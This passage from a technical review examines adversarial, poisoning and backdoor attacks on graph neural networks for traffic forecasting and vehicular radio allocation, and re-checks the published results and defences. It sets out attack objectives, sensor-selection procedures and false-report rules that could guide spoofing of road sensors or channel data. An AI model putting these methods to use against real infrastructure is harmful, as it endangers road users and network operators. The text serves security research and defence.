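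A trigger can be a set of feature values or a small subgraph. Yang and colleagues judge that subgraph triggers blend in better, but their signal can fade over several layers, while feature triggers work more reliably but are easier to detect. The first attack in their survey inserted subgraphs and succeeded in over 85% of cases, while reducing ordinary accuracy by at most 5%. Later attacks generate a different trigger for each graph. "Clean-label" attacks leave labels unchanged and put the trigger only into samples that already belong to the target class, so an inspector finds no mislabelled data.

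Federated learning is also vulnerable, because a server combines the participants' updates into one shared model. One malicious participant can train with the whole trigger, or several can each train with a piece of it. If the server takes a plain average over 100 equal participants, one attacker's update has only a hundredth of the weight in each round, so the attacker has a reason to recruit others or take part in many rounds.

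*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) reports that current graph backdoors are hard to activate in real-world scenarios, even after they have been implanted successfully. It also reports that some earlier work miscalculated success rates because nodes depend on one another. The toy graph suggests how this could happen. With two layers, c's flag also adds 0.25 to a's score, so in a test with triggers on many nodes, one trigger's effect may be counted as another's.

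Realistic limits on the trigger do not necessarily stop an attack. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) restricts triggers to plausible feature ranges and types and still reports success above 94% against randomised smoothing, a defence that combines a model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input.

### A hypothetical intersection

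Yang and colleagues illustrate the threat with a hypothetical scenario in which a graph neural network controls a traffic signal. They did not build or simulate it, and they state that backdoor threats have so far appeared only in academic research.

In the scenario, the attacker adds a fictitious traffic pattern to the peak-hour training data of one intersection and changes the matching labels from "congested" to "free-flow". The pattern consists of eight evenly spaced clusters of vehicles moving at constant speed, repeated every two minutes for three cycles. Later, the attacker reproduces it with spoofed messages or compromised roadside sensors. The model then classifies the road as nearly empty and shortens the east–west green phase, which causes a queue. The signal works normally at all other times.

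The attacker here needs to alter the training readings, the labels and the live readings. The labels may be the hardest to alter. If the operator derives them from speeds that sensors measure a few minutes later, the attacker has to falsify those measurements as well.

### Access, persistence and visibility

| | Evasion | Poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The input while the model runs | The training data, or the updates in federated learning | The training data or updates first, then the live input |
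| Persistence | Ends when the false input stops | Lasts until the operator retrains without the false data | Lasts as long as poisoning, but stays inactive without the trigger |
| Visibility | Live checks can examine the false input | Accuracy falls, if the operator has trustworthy test data | Accuracy on clean data stays normal |

Frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances to insert false data, but each update may also erase the effect of earlier poisoning. Yang and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a user's own data can easily destroy a backdoor.

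Operators also have more time to examine training data than live messages. A misbehaviour detector has to classify a position report almost at once, while operators can compare a stored report with what other vehicles and sensors recorded before and after it.

### Poisoned road-sensor data

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that poisons or backdoors a graph neural network on vehicular or traffic data. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) cites one study in which poisoning transferred between traffic forecasters of different designs, but its own attacks target models that are already trained.

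The closest detailed experiment is in *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which planted backdoors in three forecasters, using road-sensor data from the PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08 datasets. The forecasters are not graph neural networks, although a graph convolutional network generates the triggers.

The attack first trains a clean model and selects the 3% of time steps where its forecasts are worst, because backdoors are easier to implant there. At each of these steps, it adds a four-step trigger to 30% of the sensors and replaces the next seven readings, which act as labels in training, with the pattern the attacker wants the model to forecast. The trigger generator uses only earlier readings, since a live attacker could not wait for later ones.

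On PEMS03, backdoored models given triggered inputs made forecasts that differed from the attacker's pattern by 17.5 on average, compared with 35.6 for clean models on clean inputs. The 17.5 is close to the clean models' average error in forecasting real traffic, which was 17.3. On clean inputs, the backdoored models were almost as accurate as the clean ones, with an average error of 18.2. Two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing at finding the altered segments in the poisoned data.

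Optimising the trigger was not always necessary. For one forecaster, FEDformer, randomly generated triggers reduced the distance to 15.7, and optimised ones reduced it to 14.1. For TimesNet, only optimised triggers worked well (20.8, against 29.3 for random ones), and random triggers had no benefit. *BadTime* (2025) has since extended such attacks from 12-step to 720-step forecasts.

The number of sensors the attacker must control is harder to accept. Zhang considers it implausible that an attacker could rewrite the readings of 20% of a city's sensors, and Lin and colleagues used 30% in their main experiments. A backdoor attacker would have to alter the readings both in the training data and when the model is running.

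## Attacks on traffic forecasting

A traffic forecaster outputs speeds or vehicle counts, so an attack's success depends on how far it shifts the forecasts, not on whether it crosses a decision boundary. The attacker tries either to maximize the average error or to push certain forecasts in a chosen direction. A typical forecaster reads the last 12 five-minute readings from every sensor and predicts the next 12, so someone who controls one sensor can alter 12 numbers in a single input.

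The attacker also does not know the future traffic speeds that the loss compares with the forecast. At 11:30, for example, nobody knows the speeds at 11:35. The attacker therefore needs a substitute for these speeds to compute the loss and the gradient used to maximise it.

### Replacing the unknown future

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, use the forecaster's own prediction as the answer. Their substitute label is

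Ỹ = g(X) + δ

where X holds the recent readings, g is the trained forecaster, and δ is random noise between −ε/10 and ε/10, with ε the limit on the change to each reading. If the latest readings have not arrived yet, the attacker predicts those too.

The paper adds the noise to vary the direction of the attack, but the attack probably also needs it to start. If the label exactly equalled the forecast, a squared error would have zero gradient, so the attack would have no direction to step in. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny difference between the label and the forecast produces a full-sized step. Whether a particular forecast ends up too high or too low may therefore depend partly on chance.

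Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, choose the direction deliberately. They define an "opposite state" X̃: the lowest speed in the dataset for a sensor whose latest reading is above the mean, and the highest speed for a sensor below it. The attacker then solves

minimise ‖f(X + ρ) − X̃‖₂ + α · Σ_t max(0, ρ_t² − ξ)

over the perturbation ρ. The second term penalises any change larger than √ξ, and a large α makes this close to a strict limit. The attack pushes forecasts for clear roads towards congestion and forecasts for congested roads towards free flow.

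Guessing the opposite state is easier than guessing the future speed, because the guess is right whenever the speed stays on the same side of the mean. On the highway data, guesses of the opposite state were off by 0.56% on average, compared with 3.3% when the latest reading was used as the guess for the future speed. Perturbations aimed at the opposite state also did more damage.

### Choosing the sensors

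Liu, Liu and Jiang limit the attacker to a fixed share of the sensors and choose them by gradient:

1. Run a few PGD steps on all the sensors and average the resulting gradients over a batch of 64 inputs. Call the result for sensor u g_u.
2. Give each sensor the score ‖ReLU(g_u)‖₂ and select the k sensors with the highest scores.
3. Start again from the original readings and alter only the selected sensors.

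The third stage runs the masked PGD from the section on node features on the loss against Ỹ, and clips every reading to within ε of its starting value.

The ReLU in the score is an odd choice because it discards negative gradients. The score therefore ignores any harm to the forecast from lowering a sensor's reading, even though the third stage can lower it. An absolute value would count both directions.

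The selection also changes with the traffic. An attacker who always uses the top 10% of sensors needs access to every sensor that enters the top 10% during the day, which could be far more than 10% of the network.

### A limit on the damage

The same paper proves an upper bound on how far any such attack can move the model's output:

‖Z − Z′‖₂² ≤ (λβC)^(2L) · ε² · η

Here Z and Z′ are the outputs of the last layer for the true and the false readings. The other terms are:

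- η, the number of altered sensors, and ε, the limit on the change at each one. Their product ε²η is the largest squared size the perturbation can have at the input.
- λ, the most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector.
- β, the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU.
- C, the largest number of neighbours that any sensor has.
- L, the number of layers.

Each layer can enlarge the perturbation by a factor of at most λβC, and its squared size by at most (λβC)². One factor of C in the squared bound arises because the square of a sum of C numbers can be as large as C times the sum of their squares. The other arises because each sensor contributes to the sums of up to C neighbours.

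For two layers with λ = β = 1, five neighbours, ε = 0.5 and 32 altered sensors, the bound is 5⁴ · 0.25 · 32 = 5,000. But if the forecasts lie between 0 and 1, the squared differences at 325 sensors add up to at most 325 at any time step, so the bound is uninformative here. It is loose because the proof treats every link as having a weight of 1. In Kipf and Welling's network, multiplying by Â never increases the overall size of a perturbation, so C drops out and the bound falls to 8.

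The theorem and the experiments also define the perturbation budget differently. In the theorem, the change to a sensor's whole input is limited to ε, while in the experiments each of the input's 12 readings can change by up to ε, so the squared size of the total change can be 12 times larger.

### Did the error rise by 68%?

Liu, Liu and Jiang tested the attack mainly on Graph WaveNet, a forecaster that learns some of its links from data. The attacker altered 10% of the sensors in five steps of 0.1, with ε = 0.5 and speeds scaled to run from 0 to 1. They call this setting grey-box because the attacker lacks the true future, but it includes full access to the model. The simple baselines choose sensors at random or by their position in the graph. The momentum method is a variant of PGD that carries part of each step over to the next. Mean absolute errors in miles per hour were:

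| Attack | PEMS-BAY (325 sensors) | METR-LA (207 sensors) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 6.35 |
| PGD, random sensors | 4.99 | 7.89 |
| PGD, sensors with the most links | 4.91 | 7.90 |
| Momentum, most central sensors | 5.53 | 7.71 |
| PGD, sensors ranked by gradient | 6.13 | 7.72 |
| Momentum, sensors ranked by gradient | 5.67 | 7.94 |

The paper reports a 67.8% performance degradation on PEMS-BAY, but it calculates this by dividing the increase in error by the error after the attack ((6.133 − 1.975)/6.133). Relative to the clean error, the increase is 211%, so the error tripled. On METR-LA, the error rose by only 25%.

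The perturbations were very large. With ε = 0.5, each reading can move by half the range of speeds in the data. If the highest speed is 70 mph, the attacker can turn a reading of 65 mph into 30. Liu, Liu and Jiang call their constraint "human imperceptible", but a traffic engineer would surely notice a change that large. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun limit changes to 15 km/h (about 9 mph), because variations of that size occur frequently in their data.

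The evidence for ranking the sensors is mixed. On METR-LA, PGD raised the average error less when it attacked ranked sensors than when it attacked random ones, and the momentum version with ranked sensors beat the best baseline by 0.5%. The ranked attacks did better on root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses. They raised it to 13.67 and 13.86, compared with 13.37 for the best baseline.

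Even on PEMS-BAY, the ranking accounts for little of the advantage. Liu, Liu and Jiang still obtained an error of 5.90 when they used their own version of PGD on randomly chosen sensors. Ordinary PGD noise on the ranked sensors gave an error of only 4.60, below the result for random sensors. Most of the gain therefore came from optimising the changes while perturbing only the selected sensors.

The benefit of ranking sensors also depends on the model and how far ahead it forecasts. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, attacking ranked and random sensors gave nearly the same error, 3.60 and 3.61. All the attacks on another forecaster, ASTGCN, produced errors between 5.17 and 5.29. But on MTGNN, ranking increased the error from 2.15 to as much as 16.03, while the best baseline reached 5.77.

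Knowing the true future speeds helped the attacker only slightly. In a separate white-box test that used them instead of predicted labels, the error rose from 2.03 to 6.47. Access to the model helped more. In the black-box test, the attacker computed the changes on a surrogate model of a different design, and the error rose from 1.977 to 4.564. Attacking randomly chosen sensors produced seven-eighths of that increase.

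### One compromised sensor

Thirty-two sensors are a lot for an attacker to compromise. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun alter only one, and look for the one whose alteration most degrades forecasts across the whole network.

The attacker first computes one fixed perturbation for all sensors together, then applies it to each candidate sensor alone and counts the sensors whose forecasts are then off by more than 5 km/h. A genetic algorithm chooses the candidates, keeping the best ten and proposing new ones by combining their map coordinates. On a network of 200 sensors, it found the same sensor as a full search in 1,104 seconds instead of 1,795. The time saved hardly matters, since an attacker needs to find the sensor only once.

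With a limit of 15 km/h, the attack raised the percentage error of 15-minute forecasts by 15.2% for STGCN, 16.7% for DCRNN (the model of Li, Yu and colleagues) and 15.5% for Graph WaveNet. These are relative increases, so an error of 5% would become about 5.8%. Random noise at the same sensor raised the error by only about 2%. Attacking the sensor with the most links raised the error by 4.5% to 5.7%, perhaps because that sensor's many neighbours weaken the effect.

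Changing the speed readings of all 200 sensors by 2 km/h each raised the average forecast error about as much as changing the most damaging sensor's reading by 15 km/h. The average increase was modest, but the errors of 17 to 22 sensors rose by more than 30%.

One sensor can have such a wide effect partly because these models forecast recursively. A 15-minute forecast takes three passes, and each pass after the first uses the previous forecast as input, so a false reading can spread further every time. The attack requires the model's gradients, and Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun leave a black-box version to future work.

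### Queries instead of gradients

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, estimate the gradient by querying the model. Let Φ(U) be the total change in the forecasts caused by a perturbation U. The attacker draws a random matrix Δ whose entries are +1 or −1 for the readings under attack, queries the model twice, and computes

estimated slope for entry j = ( Φ(U + cΔ) − Φ(U − cΔ) ) / ( 2c · Δ_j )

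Two queries give an estimate of the slope for every reading at once. Each estimate is crude, but the errors tend to average out. Suppose Φ = 3u₁ + u₂, so the true slopes are 3 and 1. The estimates are 4 and 4 with Δ = (1, 1), and 2 and −2 with Δ = (1, −1). Averaging the two estimates for each slope gives 3 and 1.

Attacking sensor i uses b_i of the attacker's total budget B. The algorithm first runs 100 iterations with all sensors under attack and records how much each sensor's forecast changes. It then selects sensors, starting with those whose forecasts changed most per unit of budget, until the budget runs out, and optimises the perturbation for the selected sensors over 30,000 iterations.

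The experiments covered 207 detectors in Los Angeles and 179 roads in Hong Kong, with forecasts one step ahead. The attacker aimed to lower the predicted speeds. The table shows how far the average forecast moved, in km/h, for a budget of 50:

| Choice of sensors | Los Angeles, three models | Hong Kong, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 | 14.6, 8.7, 20.4 |
| Estimated by queries | 5.5, 4.4, 12.7 | 23.3, 12.2, 32.9 |
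| PageRank divided by cost | 4.7, 3.7, 5.1 | 22.6, 13.0, 34.5 |

PageRank measures a node's importance using the graph but no queries. The models are ST-GCN, T-GCN and A3T-GCN, in that order.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that Hong Kong is more vulnerable because its traffic changes drastically within a day, but the attack budget offers a simpler explanation. In their setup, attacking a sensor uses up budget equal to its number of links, which averages 14 in the Los Angeles graph and 2 in the Hong Kong graph. A budget of 50 therefore covers about 14% of the combined link count of all sensors in Hong Kong but less than 2% in Los Angeles. The same rule puts any strategy that picks well-connected sensors at a disadvantage, since it can attack only a few of them.

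The attacker has far more freedom here than the term "black-box" suggests. A false reading can be anything from zero to 150% of the true one. The 30,000 iterations also require 60,000 queries, or 200 per second if the attack must finish before the next five-minute reading. Each query must return the model's forecast for a different set of false readings, but a public traffic service shows only forecasts based on the data it actually receives.

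### A false jam on one road

All of these attacks aim to damage forecasts across the whole network. Zhang argues that a real attacker would rather make one route look slow, to clear it or to divert drivers past a chosen place. Such an attack is hard to see in the network's average error. If the forecast errors at five of the 325 PEMS-BAY sensors each grow by 39 mph, the average error rises by only 0.6 mph.

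Zhu and colleagues describe how an artist made Google Maps show an empty street as congested by pulling a handcart with 99 phones along it, without any optimisation. The phones reported their true positions and speeds, but Google Maps wrongly counted each one as a car.

Zhang's attack similarly makes false readings look like real congestion. It drops the limit on the size of each change and solves

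minimise Σ_{i∈T} Loss( f(X + δ)_i, y_jam ) + 0.02 · ‖δ‖₁ + R_space + 0.3 · R_time

T is a corridor of five connected sensors, and y_jam is a low speed the attacker wants the model to forecast. The second term keeps the number of altered readings small. R_space sums the differences between each sensor's reading and the average of its neighbours' readings. R_time sums |x_t − 2x_{t−1} + x_{t−2}|, which penalises sudden changes. For example, R_time is 0 for successive readings of 60, 55 and 50 mph, and 20 for 60, 60 and 40 mph.

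The attacker can alter the corridor and its immediate neighbours, which may be many sensors. In Zhu and colleagues' Los Angeles graph, a sensor has 14 neighbours on average. In a dense graph, a corridor and its neighbours could include close to 20% of the sensors, a share that Zhang rejects as implausible.

On PEMS-BAY, the false-jam attack raised the corridor error of an undefended Graph WaveNet to 41.1 mph. In a milder example, the attack lowered the reported speeds only from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, but the forecast fell to 31 mph while the true speed was 68.1 mph. An attack with a size limit (ε = 0.5) and no smoothness terms raised the corridor error from 1.9 to 6.1 mph. Realism alone does not explain the gap, because the size-limited attack tries to maximise the error in any direction and takes 30 steps, while the false-jam attack aims at one low speed and takes 40.

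Keeping a forecaster's design secret gives little protection, because perturbations computed on one of five designs raised the corridor error of the other four. Choosing the sensors with the most links requires only a public road map and worked best in three of four tests, while random choice worked best in the fourth. Earlier papers reported weak results for well-connected sensors, but the findings may not conflict, because Zhang measures the error at the attacked sensors, where how far a change spreads matters less.

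### Training forecasters to resist

All the attack studies except the one by Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun also tried to harden forecasters, mostly by adding attacked inputs to the training data. On PEMS-BAY, Liu, Liu and Jiang trained on their own attack and reduced the error under attack from about 6.15 to between 2.45 and 2.47, while the error on clean data rose only from 2.03 to 2.09. However, they tested this defence only against four baseline attacks, which choose sensors at random or by position in the graph. They did not test it against the attack with ranked sensors, which was the strongest in the paper and supplied the training examples.

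A later paper with the same first author fills this gap. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, trained Graph WaveNet with 10% of the sensors under attack and tested it with 20%. Under the ranked attack on PEMS-BAY, the errors were:

| Training | Clean data | Ranked attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 7.82 |
| On attacks at random sensors | 1.89 | 2.20 |
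| On attacks at ranked sensors | 1.94 | 2.23 |
| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.09 |

The defence therefore holds against the missing attack, but training on that attack was no better than training on random sensors.

In RDAT, the method proposed in the 2023 paper, a second network learns which sensors to attack while the forecaster trains. Its reward is the forecaster's error under the chosen attack minus the error that the older ranking would cause. The reward is relative because the forecaster gets harder to fool during training, so the raw error would make later choices look worse than they are. Training also keeps the forecaster's predictions close to those of its previous version so that it doesn't forget earlier attacks.

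Liu, Zhang and Liu found that attacking 10% of the sensors during training gave a steadier and more robust model than attacking 80%, which made training unstable. Always attacking the sensors with the most links failed to protect the model against attacks on other sensors. RDAT's lead over random selection under the ranked attack is small, at 0.10 mph, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.15 mph between repeated runs of the random method. On PEMS-D4, which records vehicle counts, RDAT and training on ranked sensors tied at 27.54 under that attack.

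Random deletion during training takes less computation but is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues recommend dropout, which they implement by randomly removing rows of the feature matrix. Under their query-based attack, dropout reduced the damage in three of six cases and increased it slightly or substantially in the others. In the case with the largest reduction, from 12.7 to 3.1 km/h, the model's accuracy on unperturbed data also fell from 89% to 73%. Randomly deleting links made one Hong Kong model almost three times as vulnerable.

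A forecaster's design can also make it slightly more resistant to attack. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that combines traffic patterns at several scales, and reports somewhat better resistance to feature attacks. Adding adversarial training slightly improved the model's resistance to random noise but made almost no difference when data were missing.

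### Robust to one attack, open to another

Zhang tested RDAT against the false-jam attack and found it "nearly useless". The results are more varied than that. These are errors at the corridor, in mph for the first three rows and vehicles per five minutes for the last two:

| Model and data | No defence | RDAT | Training on false jams | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
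| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

RDAT increased the error in five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. But it halved the error of STTN on PEMS-BAY, and on PeMS-D4 it protected STTN better than any other defence, including Zhang's own. Training on false jams usually helped much more than RDAT, but it was much less effective when the attack spread to sensors further away. The error of STGCN on PEMS-BAY grew from 13.7 to 34.8 mph when the attacker could reach three links beyond the corridor instead of one.

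Zhang's alternative, VetTraffic, uses a detector that compares each sensor's reading with those upstream and downstream and with the sensor's own recent past, then gives the sensor a suspicion score. A small added network uses the scores and the neighbours' readings to adjust the forecaster's input. The forecaster, already trained on false jams, stays fixed. The added network initially leaves the input unchanged, and Zhang keeps a trained version only if it lowers the error under attack on validation data.

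This improved on training alone in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the mild PEMS-BAY example, it raised the forecast from 53.9 to 60.3 mph; the true speed was 68.1 mph. Zhang says the forecast of 53.9 mph would lengthen the predicted travel time over five miles by 26%, "enough to trigger rerouting". But that is just over a minute, and the study did not simulate drivers or routing. The undefended forecast of 31 mph would more than double the predicted time.

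A detector for false traffic jams must avoid flagging real ones. VetTraffic flagged 62% to 100% of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of clean inputs. However, ordinary rush-hour traffic is an easy test because neighbouring sensors slow down together. A crash that stops traffic at one sensor before the queue reaches the next would be harder to tell from an attack, and Zhang acknowledges that the detector could flag a genuine event.

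Zhang also let the attacker take the detector into account. On Graph WaveNet and PEMS-BAY, this raised the error only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, still slightly below the 14.2 for training alone. The number of attack steps mattered more, with the error rising from 5.1 mph at 10 steps to 23.8 at 80. Zhang takes the steady rise as evidence that the defence does not simply hide its gradients from the attacker. It also means that the main comparison, which used 40 steps, understates the damage an attacker could do with more.

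## Attacks on radio resource allocation between vehicles

Researchers judge a radio controller by how much data the whole network carries under its settings. Unlike a traffic forecast, which can be checked against the speeds that follow, a transmit power has no correct value to check against, because the best power for one vehicle depends on what every other transmitter is doing at the same moment.

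The controller reads channel measurements and sets each transmitter's power, beam or subchannel. As before, the nodes of the interference graph are transmitter–receiver pairs, and its links are the paths along which one pair disturbs another. The usual goal is to maximise the weighted sum rate

R = Σ_k w_k · log₂(1 + SINR_k)

where w_k is the pair's priority weight and SINR_k its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio. The logarithm gives the bits per second that pair k can send per hertz of bandwidth. When the SINR is high, halving it costs the pair only about one bit.

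Conventional algorithms solve this problem iteratively, which takes too long in a large network whose channels keep changing. The graph neural network of Shen and colleagues sets the beams for 1,000 pairs in 6 milliseconds. Its training loss is −R, so it needs no examples of good settings.

### Four kinds of false channel report

Ghasemi and colleagues attack this network after training, by altering the channel values on their way to the central processor. The attacker falsifies either the pairs' own channels, which are node features, or the interference channels, which are link features. The budget limits either the number of altered channels or the total size of the changes. Together these choices give four attacks, all with the same objective:

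minimise Σ_{n∈A} w_n · log₂(1 + SINR′_n)

Here A is the set of attacked pairs, and SINR′_n is the ratio computed from the false channels. The ratio rises with the strength of a pair's own channel and falls with the strength of the interference, so the attacker understates the channel strength or overstates the interference.

The processor may reject values that look abnormal compared with past measurements. The attacker does not know its thresholds and instead uses the weakest and strongest own channels in the network, h_min and h_max, as limits. No false own channel may be weaker than h_min, and no false interference channel may be stronger than h_max. The resulting problems are hard to solve exactly, so Ghasemi and colleagues use simple rules:

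| Attack | Channels altered | New strength |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-limited, node | Own channels chosen at random | h_min |
| Channel-limited, link | Interference channels chosen at random | h_max |
| Power-limited, node | Own channels, strongest first | h_min |
| Power-limited, link | Interference channels, weakest first | h_max |

If an attacker lacks the power to make the full change to the first channel, it uses all its power on that channel. To apply any of the rules, the attacker needs only the channel values, not the neural network or its gradients.

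The strongest-first rule probably uses the budget poorly. Suppose h_min is 1 and two pairs with high SINRs have own channels of strength 2 and 10. Received power grows with the square of the strength, so lowering the second channel to 1 uses 9 units of budget and cuts the computed rate by 6.6 bits, or 0.74 bits per unit. Lowering the first channel to 1 uses 1 unit and cuts the rate by 2 bits.

Ghasemi and colleagues cite *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2021) for this rule. But the attacker in that paper starts with the channel whose gain affects the rate most steeply, which, by the paper's formula, is the weakest channel when the transmit powers are equal.

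### What was left of the sum rate

The simulations covered networks of 20 to 50 transmitter-receiver pairs, with each receiver 10 to 50 metres from its transmitter in the main tests. The attack level ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. It is either the share of pairs' own channels that the attack alters or the attack's power budget as a share of those channels' summed strength. A network of N pairs has N own channels but N(N − 1) interference channels, so Ghasemi and colleagues divide the level by N − 1 for link attacks to compare them fairly with attacks on own channels.

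The table shows the share of the clean sum rate that remained. The last row is a benchmark that sets the strongest own channels to zero and ignores the h_min limit.

| Attack | 30 pairs, level 0.1 | 30 pairs, level 0.9 | 50 pairs, level 0.1 | 50 pairs, level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-limited, node | 0.941 | 0.739 | 0.879 | 0.66 |
| Channel-limited, link | 0.597 | 0.056 | 0.805 | 0.214 |
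| Power-limited, node | 0.975 | 0.719 | 0.957 | 0.649 |
| Power-limited, link | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.942 |
| Own channels set to zero | 0.897 | 0.103 | 0.868 | 0.100 |

The paper's headline figure, a 95% reduction in sum rate, comes from the channel-limited link attack on 30 pairs. The same attack reduced the sum rate by about 80% with 20 pairs and 79% with 50. Ghasemi and colleagues do not explain why the reduction was largest at the middle sizes.

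The limits on the false values explain much of the gap between the two channel-limited attacks. A node attack can make a pair's own channel appear only as weak as the weakest own channel, which still belongs to a working pair. When every receiver was exactly 30 metres from its transmitter, the own channels were presumably similar in strength, and the node attack left at least 98.5% of the sum rate at every level. A link attack can make a path that carries almost nothing appear as strong as the best own channel in the network. The benchmark results confirm how much the lower limit restrains node attacks.

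The power-limited link attack does little damage because of how the paper divides the budget. With 50 pairs at level 0.9, the budget is 0.9/49 of the summed strength of the pairs' 50 own channels, or 0.92 times the strength of an average one. Raising a single weak interference channel to h_max takes more than that, so the attacker changes only one of the 2,450 interference channels before running out of budget. Increasing the level ninefold only makes that one change larger, which explains why the remaining share barely moves. The result is weak evidence of what a power-limited attacker could do to links with the same budget as the node attack.

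### Rates computed and rates delivered

A false report does not change how radio waves travel. It can reduce the real data rate only by leading the controller to choose worse settings. Let f(h) be the settings that the controller chooses when it receives the channel values h, and let R(v; h) be the sum rate of settings v on channels h. If h is true and h′ is false, an attack produces two different sum rates:

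- computed by the controller: R( f(h′); h′ )
- available on the road: R( f(h′); h )

An example with two pairs shows how much these can differ. Each pair's own channel has a power gain of 1, each interference path has a gain of 0.05, and the noise power is 0.05. Each transmitter is either on at power 1 or off, and both pairs have a priority weight of 1.

| False report | Controller's choice | Computed rate | Rate on true channels |
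|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both on | 6.92 | 6.92 |
| Both interference gains reported as 1 | Both on, ignoring the report | 1.93 | 6.92 |
| Both interference gains reported as 1 | One on, the best choice for the report | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Pair 1's own gain reported as 0.1 | Both on, the best choice for the report | 4.46 | 6.92 |

In the second row, the computed rate falls by 72% but the real rate does not fall. For the controller in the third row, the computed rate falls by less, but the real rate falls by 37%. The computed rate can therefore rank two controllers in the wrong order.

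Ghasemi and colleagues do not state whether their results show the computed rate or the real one. Their objective uses the false channels, and they write that the attacked ratios "computed at the CPU" will be very small, which suggests the computed rate. The benchmark is consistent with this, since setting 90% of the pairs' own channels to zero left about 10% of the sum rate, as it would if each of those pairs contributed zero to the formula. But the real sum rate could fall in the same way if the controller switched those pairs off, so the benchmark is not conclusive.

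In the link attack, level 0.9 with 30 pairs should mean 27 altered links out of 870 under the adjusted budget. Chosen at random, these would affect about 18 receivers and leave 12 with entirely true measurements. If the beams had stayed the same, those 12 pairs alone would have kept about 40% of the sum rate on average, but only 5.6% remained in total. Either the experiment altered more links than the adjustment implies, or the false links led the network to choose much worse beams for pairs whose own data were true. In the second case, those pairs did lose most of their rate, although others might have gained. The published figures therefore do not establish how much data the attacks would stop, but recalculating the sum rate with the beams chosen under attack and the true channels would.

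In the system Kim and colleagues study, the base station uses the reported channels to set both the transmit powers and the data rate. The receiver gets that rate if the real channel can carry it. Otherwise, it cannot decode the data and gets nothing.

Under this rule, a loss in the computed rate can become a real loss, because the transmitter slows down needlessly. In the second row of the example, the pairs would send only 1.93 bits in total. Making the channels look better would do more harm. If the attacker reported no interference, the controller would set each pair's rate at 4.39 bits, but the true channels could carry only 3.46, so neither receiver would decode anything. Ghasemi and colleagues considered only reports that make channels look worse.

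Kim and colleagues studied one base station serving three users, with an ordinary neural network rather than a graph neural network. The attacker either disturbs the channel measurements or is a user that reports false ones. It computes the changes on a surrogate model. These attacks reduced the lowest rate among the users much more than scaling down the reported gains did, and they still worked when the attacker's knowledge of the channels was slightly wrong.

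### Large changes and motionless pairs

The changes to the channels are large. If signal power falls by 37.6 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, raising the channel from an interferer 100 metres away to the strength of a 10-metre link increases its power about 5,800 times. (This uses the usual base-10 logarithm. Ghasemi and colleagues print base 2, which would make the increase far larger.) A limit of h_max allows this because it is the same for every path. Comparing the altered channel with the two vehicles' reported positions would give good reason to reject it.

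Ghasemi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows every channel exactly. They list this among the study's limitations, along with assuming a single attacker and leaving out the attacker's own radio path to the processor. They expect the assumptions to hold better in static environments.

Each simulated network is a random layout in which nothing moves. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second, about 60 wavelengths at the 5.9 GHz used for vehicle radio. Reflections can strengthen or weaken a channel over a fraction of a wavelength, so the channel values an attacker has just learned may already be out of date.

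### A test based on eigenvalues

Ghasemi and colleagues also propose a way for the processor to detect the attacks. It arranges all the reported channels in one array and computes the array's singular values, which the paper calls eigenvalues. These summarise the whole set of channels and give one number per pair. The processor then looks for the theoretical distribution Q that best matches the observed distribution P, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

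D = max_σ | P(σ) − Q(σ) |

Here P(σ) is the share of observed values no greater than σ, and Q(σ) is the share that the theoretical distribution predicts. A match counts only if D is below a critical value, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Of 84 candidate distributions, Johnson's SU, a flexible four-parameter distribution, best fit the 1,000 values from 25 clean networks of 40 pairs. Its distance was 0.0296, just below the critical value of 0.0327. Three of the four attacks, tested on networks of 50 pairs, shifted the distribution's parameters but not its type. The channel-limited link attack changed the type, for example to a non-central Student's t distribution at level 0.1 and a generalised extreme value distribution at levels 0.5 and 0.7.

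The paper's results for clean networks undermine the test. With 2,000 values or more, the distances for Johnson's SU were 0.028 to 0.038, above the critical values of 0.015 to 0.023 at every network size. With 50 pairs and 200 to 500 values, the best match for clean data was the non-central Student's t, the same distribution type that the link attack produced at level 0.1. A processor that raised an alarm whenever the type changed would therefore raise false alarms.

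Ghasemi and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and they set no threshold for a suspicious shift in the parameters. The power-limited node attack barely shifted three of the four parameters at levels up to 0.3, although the sum rate for 50 pairs had already fallen by 11%. Collecting 1,000 values from 50 pairs takes 20 snapshots of the network, so a short attack could end before the processor had enough data.

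### Spectrum sharing on the road

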